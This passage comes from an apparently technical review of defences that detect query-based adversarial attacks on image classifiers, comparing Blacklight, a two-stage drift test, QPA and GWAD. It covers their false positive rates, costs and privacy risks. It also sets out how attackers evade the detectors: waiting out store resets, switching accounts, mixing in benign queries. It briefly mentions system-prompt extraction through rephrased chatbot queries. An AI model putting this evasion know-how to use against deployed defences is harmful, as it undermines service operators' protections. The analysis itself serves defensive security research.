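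In *Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026) replayed requests from this collection in their original order to see how often a service could reuse earlier computation. About 27% of requests repeated an earlier image exactly, and about 82% of those repeats came within three minutes. Clearing the store every day or two would therefore prevent few of these matches.

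Another 33% of requests had no exact match but resembled an earlier image. Gao and colleagues mention typical causes such as screenshots with one small change, revised documents that keep the same template, and successive video frames. They used a loose similarity threshold of 0.8 on a neural network's features, and Blacklight would probably miss many of these matches, so the 33% is not an estimate of false positives.

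The 27% may also be too high for an ordinary classifier, because chatbot users often ask several questions about one picture and the replayed requests included the site's sample pictures. But a security camera, which few people connect to a chatbot, could produce a much higher rate than either figure.

Pictures on the web are even more repetitive. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) describes a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware that began with 1.45 million images from the web, 53% of which were exact copies of others. Removing the copies and adding 80,000 pictures from public sources brought the total to 762,129 images, in 389,169 groups of near-duplicates. Many near-duplicates were the same photograph resized, recompressed or marked with a reseller's watermark. A classifier for online shops would receive many of the same pictures, although customer traffic differs from a web crawl.

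Some research datasets are repetitive too. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies and found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the 320,000 training pages. Calibrating a detector on these scans would produce a very different threshold from calibrating it on CIFAR-10.

### Different products on the same white background

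Two pictures of different things can also match because they share a layout. *MONET* (2026) used a 64-bit perceptual hash to find copies in a large image collection. The hash gave a pill icon, a shoe and a memory card codes that differed by only one bit, because each was a small object centred on a white background. In an early version of *E-Waste-Bench*, the same kind of error put 76,558 product photographs into a single group. The grouping method chained matches, so two pictures could be linked through a series of others without matching each other.

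Blacklight preserves much more detail than these hashes, but it has the same weakness with plain backgrounds. Suppose two 224-by-224 product photographs are pure white except for a central square of 112 by 112 pixels. About 71% of their 50-value windows lie entirely in the white area. The salt does not make these windows differ, because both photographs have the same values at the same positions. With 70% of windows in common, the earlier formula gives an upper limit of 99.8% on the chance of a flag, so Blacklight would almost certainly flag the second product.

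It would probably do so even if the second background were black, because the bin formula wraps around at 255, which always puts pure black and pure white in the same bin.

### Blacklight on ImageNet, Flickr and video

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight on three kinds of benign traffic. The first was the set of a million ImageNet pictures described earlier, of which Blacklight flagged 0.37%.

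The second test used pictures of similar subjects. The researchers randomly chose 20 ImageNet labels, such as "snail" and "toaster", and downloaded 80,000 Flickr photographs for each. The average false positive rate was again 0.37%, but it ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail".

For the third test, they extracted 587,137 frames from the YouTube Faces videos. Blacklight flagged 1.74% of the frames they sent.

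Before the Flickr and video tests, however, the researchers removed every picture that was pixel-for-pixel identical to another, an average of 1,036 pictures per Flickr keyword and 33,227 video frames. Blacklight would have flagged all of these. The last column of the table estimates the false positive rate if they had stayed in, assuming that one copy of each picture was already in the test and that the 80,000 Flickr pictures per keyword include the duplicates.

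| Benign images | Number | Exact duplicates removed | Reported rate | Estimated rate with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000,000 | none reported | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| Flickr, average keyword | 80,000 | 1,036 | 0.37% | 1.7% |
| Flickr, "fly" | 80,000 | 188 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Flickr, "snail" | 80,000 | 350 | 1.01% | 1.4% |
| Flickr, "toaster" | 80,000 | 3,298 | 0.37% | 4.5% |
| YouTube Faces | 587,137 | 33,227 | 1.74% | 7.3% |

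For video, the calculation is (33,227 + 0.0174 × 553,910) / 587,137 = 7.3%. Exact duplicates would have caused more than three-quarters of the flags in both the average Flickr test and the video test. With duplicates included, "toaster" had the highest rate of all 20 keywords, although its rate without them was average.

Removing duplicates was reasonable for measuring how Blacklight treats pictures that are similar but not identical. But the resulting false positive rate is not that of the system the paper describes, which has no special rule for exact copies.

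The duplicates explain only part of the difference from the 31.68% that Li, Zhang and colleagues measured on YouTube Faces, since the original test gives only 7.3% even with the duplicates restored. The window length might account for some of the rest, but neither paper reports it for this test. By the earlier estimate, two frames that differ by noise of 0.005 share about 33 hash values with windows of 20 but only 18 with windows of 50, so Blacklight would flag the pair at the shorter length but usually not at the longer one. The two groups may also have cropped or resized the frames differently.

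### How many flags are correct?

A rate of 0.37% sounds low, but in a million benign queries it produces 3,700 wrong flags. Whether that is a large number depends partly on how many correct flags come with them. If A is the number of attack queries, B the number of benign ones, c the detection coverage and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = cA / (cA + fB)

Suppose a service receives a million benign queries in a day, along with one attack of 10,000 queries. If the detector flags 9,700 of the attack queries (97%) and 3,700 benign ones, about 72% of its flags are correct. On a day with no attack, all of its flags are wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates and for a shorter attack, again with a million benign queries and 97% of the attack flagged.

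| False positive rate | Wrong flags | Correct, no attack | Correct, attack of 1,000 queries | Correct, attack of 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.37% | 3,700 | 0% | 21% | 72% |
| 1.74% | 17,400 | 0% | 5% | 36% |
| 7.3% | 73,000 | 0% | 1% | 12% |

The share of flags that are correct depends as much on how often attacks occur as on the detector. If the 10,000-query attack comes on one day in ten, the detector raises 37,000 wrong flags and 9,700 correct ones over ten days, so only 21% are correct. If the attack comes on one day in a hundred, fewer than 3% are correct. No operator seems to have published how often such attacks occur.

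Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of flags that were correct in a test where one query in every hundred was an attack. On ImageNet, 88% of Blacklight's flags were correct during the NES attack, but only 30% during SurFree and 18% during the Boundary Attack. Its false positive rate was similar throughout, between 0.11% and 0.14%. But Blacklight flagged 98% of the NES queries and only 5% of SurFree's and 3% of the Boundary Attack's, so false positives made up more of its flags during the attacks it detected poorly.

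Mistakes can make up a much larger share of flagged customers than of flagged queries. The 9,700 correct flags may all come from one attacker, while the 3,700 wrong ones may come from thousands of people. Suppose 100,000 customers send ten pictures each, and each picture has an independent 0.37% chance of being wrongly flagged. About 3,640 customers would then receive at least one wrong flag. If the attacker used a single account, only about one in 3,600 flagged accounts would belong to an attacker, even though 72% of the flags were correct.

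Wrong flags fall unevenly across customers. Even with an average rate of 0.37%, most customers might never be flagged, while one with a fixed camera could have nearly every frame flagged, making the service useless to them.

### What does a mistake cost?

Loosening the threshold is worthwhile as long as catching more attack queries does more good than flagging more benign ones does harm. The next table uses invented but plausible figures for a day with a million benign queries and an attack of 10,000 queries. Each blocked attack query is worth 1 point, and the last three columns show the total benefit under different penalties per wrong flag.

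| Threshold | Attack queries flagged | Benign queries flagged | Cost 0.01 | Cost 0.1 | Cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 9,000 | 500 | 8,995 | 8,950 | 8,500 |
| Middle | 9,700 | 3,700 | 9,663 | 9,330 | 6,000 |
| Loose | 9,900 | 17,400 | 9,726 | 8,160 | −7,500 |

The loose threshold is best when the penalty for a wrong flag is 0.01, the middle one when it is 0.1, and the tight one when it is 1. If attacks came on only one day in ten, the average daily benefit of blocking them would be a tenth as large, and the tight threshold would already be best at a penalty of 0.1. The model is simplified in that it gives every blocked query the same value, although the last few answers before an attack succeeds may matter far more than the first few hundred.

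Rejecting a flagged query is meant to deny an innocent customer only one answer. But a rejected customer will often try again with the same picture, and the store now contains its fingerprint, so Blacklight rejects it again until the next reset. Blacklight can also reject a picture the customer uploaded only once, if the connection drops before the answer arrives and the customer's software automatically resends it. Of the possible responses, rejection does the least harm per mistake, and it must catch a large share of an attack's queries to stop the attack. Both favour a fairly loose threshold.

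Wrongly banning an account can cut a business off from a service it depends on. With a false positive rate of 0.37% and independent flags, a customer who sends 100 pictures has a 31% chance of receiving at least one flag. If the service waits for five flags before banning, the chance of a wrong ban falls to about 0.004%, while an attack with 97% coverage usually reaches five flags within its first seven queries. Waiting does not help a customer with a fixed camera, whose flags are far from independent. A service that bans accounts can use a tight threshold, because even 50% coverage soon produces five flags on any account an attacker keeps using. However, an attacker with many accounts can avoid bans by leaving each account after four flags.

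If a person spent one minute reviewing each flag, 3,700 wrong flags would take 62 hours. One reviewer who works eight hours a day can handle 480 flags, or 0.048% of a million queries, so the number of staff limits how loose the threshold can be. Reviewing matching pictures as a group would save much of this time, since thousands of flags from one attack would form a single case. A person is too slow to stop an attack that needs only a hundred answers, so review is better suited to deciding whether to ban an account after the system has rejected its queries. Reviewers also need to see the pictures, but Blacklight stores only hashes, so the service would have to keep a copy of each flagged image and of the one it matched.

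A shared store of hashes also lets someone cause false flags on purpose. A competitor could send the service every product photograph in a shop's catalogue. When the shop sent the same pictures later that day, the detector would flag them all, and a service that bans flagged accounts would ban the shop.

### Answering exact repeats from a cache

A service could avoid many of these mistakes by caching its answers and reusing them for exact copies of earlier pictures, before the detector checks for similarity. An attacker gains nothing by sending the same picture twice to a classifier that always gives it the same answer. If the classifier adds random noise to its answers as a defence, caching also stops the attacker from averaging out the noise by repeating a query.

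AI services already use similar caches to save computation. *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes a system that decodes each image and applies the cryptographic hash SHA-256 to its pixel values, so it recognises the same picture whether it arrives as a file, a web link or encoded text. On a match, the system reuses its stored analysis and saves 1.5 to 4 seconds of image processing. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a million pictures would need only 32 MB for the hashes, plus space for the stored analyses.

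With such a cache, the duplicates that Li, Shan and colleagues removed would no longer cause false positives, so their reported rates of 0.37% on Flickr and 1.74% on video are reasonable estimates for Blacklight with a cache, at least for traffic like theirs.

The cache must not answer a query that the detector rejected, because an attacker could then get an answer by sending the same picture again. The cache also doesn't help with near-duplicates, because their SHA-256 hashes differ.

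AdvQDet suggests also repeating the earlier answer for near-duplicates. This is riskier, because when someone walks into view of a security camera, most of the frame stays the same, and the service might repeat the answer it gave for the empty room. Gao and colleagues encountered this problem with documents, where two nearly identical bank statements can differ in the one entry a customer asks about. Their system therefore recomputes the parts of a picture that seem most relevant to the new question, instead of reusing the whole earlier analysis.

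### What the stored codes reveal

A shared query store creates a privacy risk even if nobody breaks into it. Anyone can send a picture, such as a page from a confidential document, and see whether the service rejects it. A rejection on the first attempt suggests that someone else recently sent nearly the same picture. A shared cache can leak the same information by returning an answer faster than usual. Giving each customer a separate cache would prevent the timing leak, but the cache would no longer help when two customers upload the same popular picture. Only a separate query store for each customer would prevent the leak through rejections, and that would let attackers evade detection by switching accounts.

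If someone steals the stored hashes, the risk depends on the kind of hash. For perceptual hashes, *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* trained a network on 1,000 images to reconstruct pictures from their hashes. It measures success by hashing each reconstruction and counting the bits that match the original's hash. The paper overstates its worst result, a match of around 50%, by interpreting it as recovering half of the image's features. Two unrelated pictures would also match on about half their bits if each bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1. Madden and colleagues concluded that the hashes they tested protect privacy well enough.

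Blacklight's hashes are cryptographic and salted, so someone who stole only the hashes could learn almost nothing about the pictures. If they stole the salts too, they could compute the fingerprint of any known picture and check whether a customer had sent it.

The thief could also try to recover unknown pictures by guessing. A window of 20 values, each in one of six bins, has about 3.7 quadrillion possible contents. A machine that tried a billion per second would finish in about 42 days, and the results would apply to every window in the store. That would reveal the rounded contents of the 50 windows in each small picture's fingerprint. Windows of 50 values have far too many possible contents to try them all, although a thief could still guess the ones from blank areas.

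## Can checking a sequence of queries make a looser threshold safe?

Most of the rules described so far flag a new query that closely matches a stored one, though Chen's detector averages fifty distances. With a matching rule, a loose threshold catches more attack queries but also more harmless near-duplicates. A sequence-level detector uses the loose threshold only to select suspicious queries, then applies a second test to check whether they look like an attack when taken together.

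Suppose the first stage flags 5% of benign queries and 99% of attack queries. If the second stage clears 98% of the flagged benign queries and confirms 95% of the flagged attack queries, the overall false positive rate is 0.1% and the coverage is 94%. This calculation assumes the second stage makes its mistakes at random. If it fails on fixed cameras, for example, it will fail on nearly every frame from the same few customers.

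### Collecting suspects

The two-stage detector that Lee and colleagues published in 2026 starts much like Blacklight, but its bins are 80 brightness steps wide instead of 50. For each query, it randomly picks 45 windows of 20 values on CIFAR-10, or 75 windows of 50 values on ImageNet.

The rounding includes some chance. After finding the bin for a value x, the system sometimes adds 1 to the bin number, with probability

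(1/w) × (x mod q)/q

where w is the window length, q is the bin width and x mod q is how far x lies above the bottom of its bin. A value three-quarters of the way up its bin has a 3.75% chance of moving up when w = 20. The randomness is meant to stop an attacker from working out exactly how much change the detector tolerates.

The printed CIFAR-10 settings are not quite consistent. If values are spread evenly within their bins, the random rounding changes about 40% of the windows, so an exact copy of a stored picture would usually match on only about 27 of 45, below the threshold of 33. The formula also adds a secret salt, but it is between 0 and 1, so it cannot move a whole-number pixel value into another bin. The working system probably differs from the formula in both respects.

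The threshold of 7 matches out of 75 is loose on ImageNet. Based on the earlier window estimate, and allowing for the random rounding, two copies of a picture should still match at noise of about 0.01, roughly three times what Blacklight tolerates on ImageNet.

A query that passes the threshold joins a group of similar earlier queries. The system keeps a limited number of groups and drops those that have gone longest without a new member. Once a group has at least 15 queries, each query added to it triggers the second test.

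### Do the scores drift?

The second test uses the classifier's confidence scores rather than the pixels. It takes the label that the classifier gave to the first query in the group and lists the classifier's confidence in that label for every query since. The service can do this even if it shows customers only labels, because the classifier computes the scores anyway.

Lee and colleagues argue that an attacker chooses each query in the light of earlier answers, so the scores should follow one another, whereas scores for similar benign pictures should vary independently. They check this with the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for serial correlation, meaning that each value in a series helps to predict later ones. The test statistic is

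Q = n(n + 2) × Σ ρₖ²/(n − k), for k from 1 to h

where n is the number of scores, ρₖ is the correlation between scores k places apart, and h is the largest gap considered. A large Q gives a small p-value, the probability of a Q at least that large if the scores were independent. The detector flags the group if p is below 0.025.

The example below uses the same 15 scores in two different orders and considers only neighbouring scores (h = 1).

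| Series | Scores | ρ₁ | Q | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77, 0.76 | 0.80 | 11.7 | 0.0006 |
| Patternless | 0.85, 0.78, 0.80, 0.89, 0.84, 0.90, 0.82, 0.77, 0.79, 0.86, 0.88, 0.76, 0.83, 0.87, 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

The detector would flag the first series and clear the second. With 15 scores and h = 1, the correlation has to be above about 0.53 or below about -0.53.

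Lee's group chose the p-value cut-off using sequences of 15 queries, taken either from the Square attack or from randomly chosen benign pictures. At 0.025, the test caught every attack sequence and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones. It caught 98% of the attack sequences at 0.02, 73% at 0.015 and 52% at 0.01. Nearly half of the attack sequences therefore had p-values between 0.01 and 0.025, so an attack with slightly less regular scores than Square's could easily land above the cut-off and be missed. Square is also a convenient choice for tuning because it keeps only changes that improve the score, which makes the scores drift.

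### Attacks, noisy copies and camera frames

In their clearest test, Lee and colleagues made 100 sequences of 50 queries for each of four types. Each attack sequence contained the first 50 queries of an attack, with 20 sequences from each of five attacks. The other three types were unrelated dataset pictures, copies of one picture with random noise, and successive camera frames. The table gives the number of sequences flagged out of 100. As before, the tuned settings are those with the highest overall accuracy.

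| Detector and settings | Attacks | Unrelated pictures | Noisy copies | Camera frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 97 | 100 |
| Blacklight, tuned, CIFAR-10 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-stage, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blacklight, default, ImageNet | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned, ImageNet | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-stage, ImageNet | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

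Blacklight could catch every attack or avoid flagging any camera, but not both. The tuning sharpened the contrast because it again favoured settings that flag little. The paper also understates default Blacklight's accuracy, giving 26% and 28% when the counts in the table work out at 51% and 53%.

The two-stage system's perfect scores come from small samples. Catching 20 sequences out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 83% for that attack. Flagging none of 100 camera sequences is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. A camera that sends one frame per second produces 1,728 sequences of 50 frames a day, and at 3.6%, about 62 of them would be flagged.

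The camera sequences produced fewer false alarms than expected from the second test. With a cut-off of 0.025, the test should wrongly flag about one in 40 series of independent scores, or 5 of the 200 camera sequences, and more if it runs again every time a group grows. One possible reason for the difference is that many camera sequences never formed a group of 15, so the first stage cleared them without testing their scores.

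### The mixed stream and the delay

The 31% and 42% figures given earlier for default Blacklight come from a different test, which mixed attack queries with dataset pictures and camera stills. In that test, Lee and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of flagged queries that are benign, rather than the share of benign queries that are flagged.

The paper defines the true positive rate as the share of flagged queries that belong to an attack. Under that definition, the true and false positive rates should add up to 100%, but Blacklight's averages on CIFAR-10 are 97% and 31%. The usual definitions, the shares of attack queries and of benign queries that are flagged, fit better. The stills make up 29% of the benign queries, so a detector that flagged nearly all of them and little else would have a false positive rate close to 31%.

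On CIFAR-10, the two-stage system had a 100% detection rate and a 0% false positive rate. On ImageNet, it caught 98% to 100% of each attack, with an average false positive rate of 6%, which the researchers attributed to images with overlapping backgrounds. That 6% means 420 of the 7,000 benign queries under the usual definition, but only about 64 under the printed definition, given 20 attacks of 50 queries each in the stream.

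Detection took an average of about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Since each attack contributed only 50 queries, a system that first reacts at the 45th can reject at most six of them (12%) as they arrive. The reported rates near 100% must therefore include queries that the service answered before it detected the attack. Detecting an attack this late may be enough for a ban, but it is of little use to a service that relies on rejecting queries, particularly against score-based attacks that need only 50 to 116 queries.

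The system at least needs little computation. Without a graphics card, it processed a stream of about 30,000 queries in one minute on CIFAR-10 and two and a half minutes on ImageNet, or 2 and 5 milliseconds per query.

Lee and colleagues also ran OARS, which adapts existing attacks to a detector, against the first stage alone, and it never succeeded within 50,000 queries. But in their tests it never succeeded against default Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues recorded success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks against Blacklight. Lee's version of OARS was evidently much weaker, so its failure against the new system is weak evidence that the system resists OARS.

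### Harmless video can drift too

A classifier's confidence in "car" rises frame by frame as a car drives slowly towards a fixed camera, and its confidence in almost everything falls at dusk. Either sequence could produce the drifting series in the example, and the Ljung–Box test doesn't identify why scores are correlated.

Research on the camera footage counts against the assumption of independence. Lee's group cites Chan and Vasconcelos (2005), *Probabilistic Kernels for the Classification of Auto-Regressive Visual Processes*, as the source of its stills. That paper describes its videos as best modelled by autoregressive processes, in which each value depends on those before it. The same researchers model road traffic similarly in *Classification and retrieval of traffic video using auto-regressive stochastic processes* (2005). Correlated frames need not give correlated scores, since a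 classifier may be equally sure of every frame, but independence should be measured for each camera rather than assumed.

Neither of Lee's experiments is a strong test of this point. The mixed stream contained randomly chosen stills in shuffled order, which removes any drift. The 100 camera sequences kept their order, but each covered only 50 frames.

The opposite problem is that many attack queries are independent of one another. NES and HSJA query a batch of noisy copies of one image before using any of the answers, so the scores within a batch should be as patternless as those from a static camera. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that HSJA uses 96% of its queries for such sampling. A group that spans several batches may still show a pattern, because the level of the scores changes from one batch to the next. Lee's group tested five attacks, which did not include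 NES, and used only the first 50 queries of each. For HSJA, those queries include the initial search for the decision boundary, when scores change in large steps.

### Query Provenance Analysis

Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), a 2024 system by Li, Zhang and colleagues, uses the connections between queries instead of their scores. It computes PIHA's code for each new query and links the query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a minimum, using that similarity as the link's weight. An attack forms a large connected group because each batch of noisy copies links to the image at its centre and the next batch starts from a nearby point, while most benign queries remain unlinked.

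The system sets a loose minimum for similarity, at the 90th percentile of the values among the roughly 1,000 benign pictures it starts with. This rules out only links that ordinary unrelated pictures would also form.

A group's anomaly score is the sum of its link weights. Fifteen attack queries joined by 14 links of 0.6 score 8.4, while two nearly identical holiday photographs joined by one link of 0.98 score 0.98. An attacker who makes every pair of queries less alike lowers each weight, but the total still grows with every query. An average would not grow this way, and it would rank the photographs above the attack.

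To decide which scores are too high, QPA uses Grubbs's test, which measures how far the largest value lies above the mean:

G = (largest score − mean score) / standard deviation

Suppose there are 20 groups: ten score 0.5, nine score 1.5 and the attack scores 8.4. The mean is 1.35 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so G, the attack's distance from the mean in standard deviations, is 4.1. The system uses a strict significance level of 1%, at which a G above 2.88 marks an outlier among 20 values. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) The test then removes the outlier and repeats until it finds no more.

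Finally, a small neural network trained on the shapes of attack and benign groups checks each outlier group that has at least 15 queries. In tests with HSJA, removing the network raised the average false positive rate from almost zero to 5.29%. Removing the minimum similarity raised the rate to 1.31% on three datasets and made detection fail completely on ImageNet.

The next table averages the results for six attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebaHQ, with one attack query in every hundred. It leaves out MNIST, which PIHA cannot handle. The last column gives the share of attacks that succeeded with OARS.

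| Detector | Coverage | False positive rate | Queries to detection | OARS success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 67% | 0.08% | 5 | 84% |
| PIHA | 77% | 0.17% | 5 | 88% |
| QPA | 96% | 0.04% | 20 | 4% |

Most of the gain in coverage comes from detecting the Boundary Attack and SurFree. On ImageNet, QPA flagged 99% of the queries from both, nearly all of which Blacklight had missed. But on CIFAR-10, it flagged fewer of QEBA's queries than Blacklight did (76% against 95%). OARS attacks also succeeded most often against QPA on CIFAR-10, at 20% for Square and 18% for QEBA, because those attacks sometimes finish within ten queries, before a group can reach 15.

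QPA clears its store every 24 hours. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who paused after each detection and resumed after the reset would need 333 days. They divide the average length of an attack, 6,721 queries, by the 20 queries available per day, but a few very slow attacks dominate that average. The same calculation gives four days for SurFree on CIFAR-10, which needs about 167 queries and which QPA detects after about 45.

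On the frames from 100 YouTube Faces videos, QPA had a false positive rate of 0.23%, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that attack queries form one dense cluster, while changes of angle and lighting split benign video into several scattered clusters.

The choice of test data may also have helped. Grubbs's test compares groups with one another, and no single group stands out among 100 videos of broadly similar length. A service might instead receive unrelated photographs plus the frames from one fixed camera. A hundred nearly identical frames joined by 99 links of 0.95 would score 94, far above the attack in the example, and only the neural network could then prevent the camera's owner from being flagged. The researchers trained that network on the same six attacks they used to test it, so how well it judges unfamiliar shapes is uncertain.

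*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies the same approach to chatbots, where attackers rephrase a question many times to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. It links similar queries, runs Grubbs's test on the groups and passes outliers to a classifier. It avoids a fixed threshold because the scores depend on the volume and similarity of traffic, which vary between services and over time. A relative test adapts to these changes, but it also makes one customer's risk of being flagged depend on what everyone else is sending.

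### The angle between successive changes

Park and colleagues use no similarity threshold in the basic version of their detector, GWAD. It subtracts each query from the next and measures the cosine of the angle between consecutive differences.

For random sampling, this cosine is almost constant. Suppose an attacker sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where the u's are independent noise patterns of length 1. In an image with thousands of values, such patterns are nearly at right angles to each other. The differences between successive queries, u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂, each have length √2. Multiplying them value by value and summing gives −1, because u₂ appears in both with opposite signs. The cosine is therefore −1/(√2 × √2) = −0.5, the characteristic value for HSJA. A version of NES that sends x + u and then x − u for each noise pattern u gives −0.71.

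The cosine for three unrelated photographs also averages −0.5, for the same reason, but it varies widely. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* gives a variance of 0.148 for CIFAR-10 pictures, or a standard deviation of 0.38. For pure noise in 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation should be about 0.02. GWAD collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram, and a small neural network detects the narrow peaks.

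It detected at least 99.4% of the query sequences from six attacks, and all of those from QEBA and SurFree, which it had not seen in training. OARS succeeded in at most 5% of runs. The false positive rates on benign images follow.

| Benign images | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared pictures from aircraft | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% |
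| Nearly identical film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

GWAD does well when the camera moves but badly when almost nothing changes. The geometry suggests that this is because successive frames of a still scene differ only by the camera's electronic noise. That noise is independent from frame to frame, so the cosines gather at −0.5, just as they do for HSJA. Lee's test has the opposite strengths, since its scores show no pattern when the scene is still but may show one when it changes.

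The method also depends on attack queries arriving one after another. Park and colleagues found that detection stayed perfect with up to 1.5 benign queries for every attack query, but fell to about 80% with two and practically zero with ten. On a busy service, benign queries outnumber attack queries by far more than ten to one, even if the attacker does nothing to mix them.

Their remedy, an extended version called GWAD+, brings back a similarity check as a first stage. It reduces each picture to a 32-by-32 drawing of its edges and compares it with the previous 100. Only queries that resemble a recent one go on to the angle test. With ten benign queries per attack query, this restored detection to more than 99%. If only one query in a thousand belonged to the attack, the previous attack query would usually have dropped off a list of 100 before the next one arrived, so the list would have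 to be much longer or separate for each account. The researchers tried lists of up to 1,000 with little loss of detection. They did not report GWAD+'s false positive rate on the film frames, which would pass the similarity check and reach the angle test as attack queries do.
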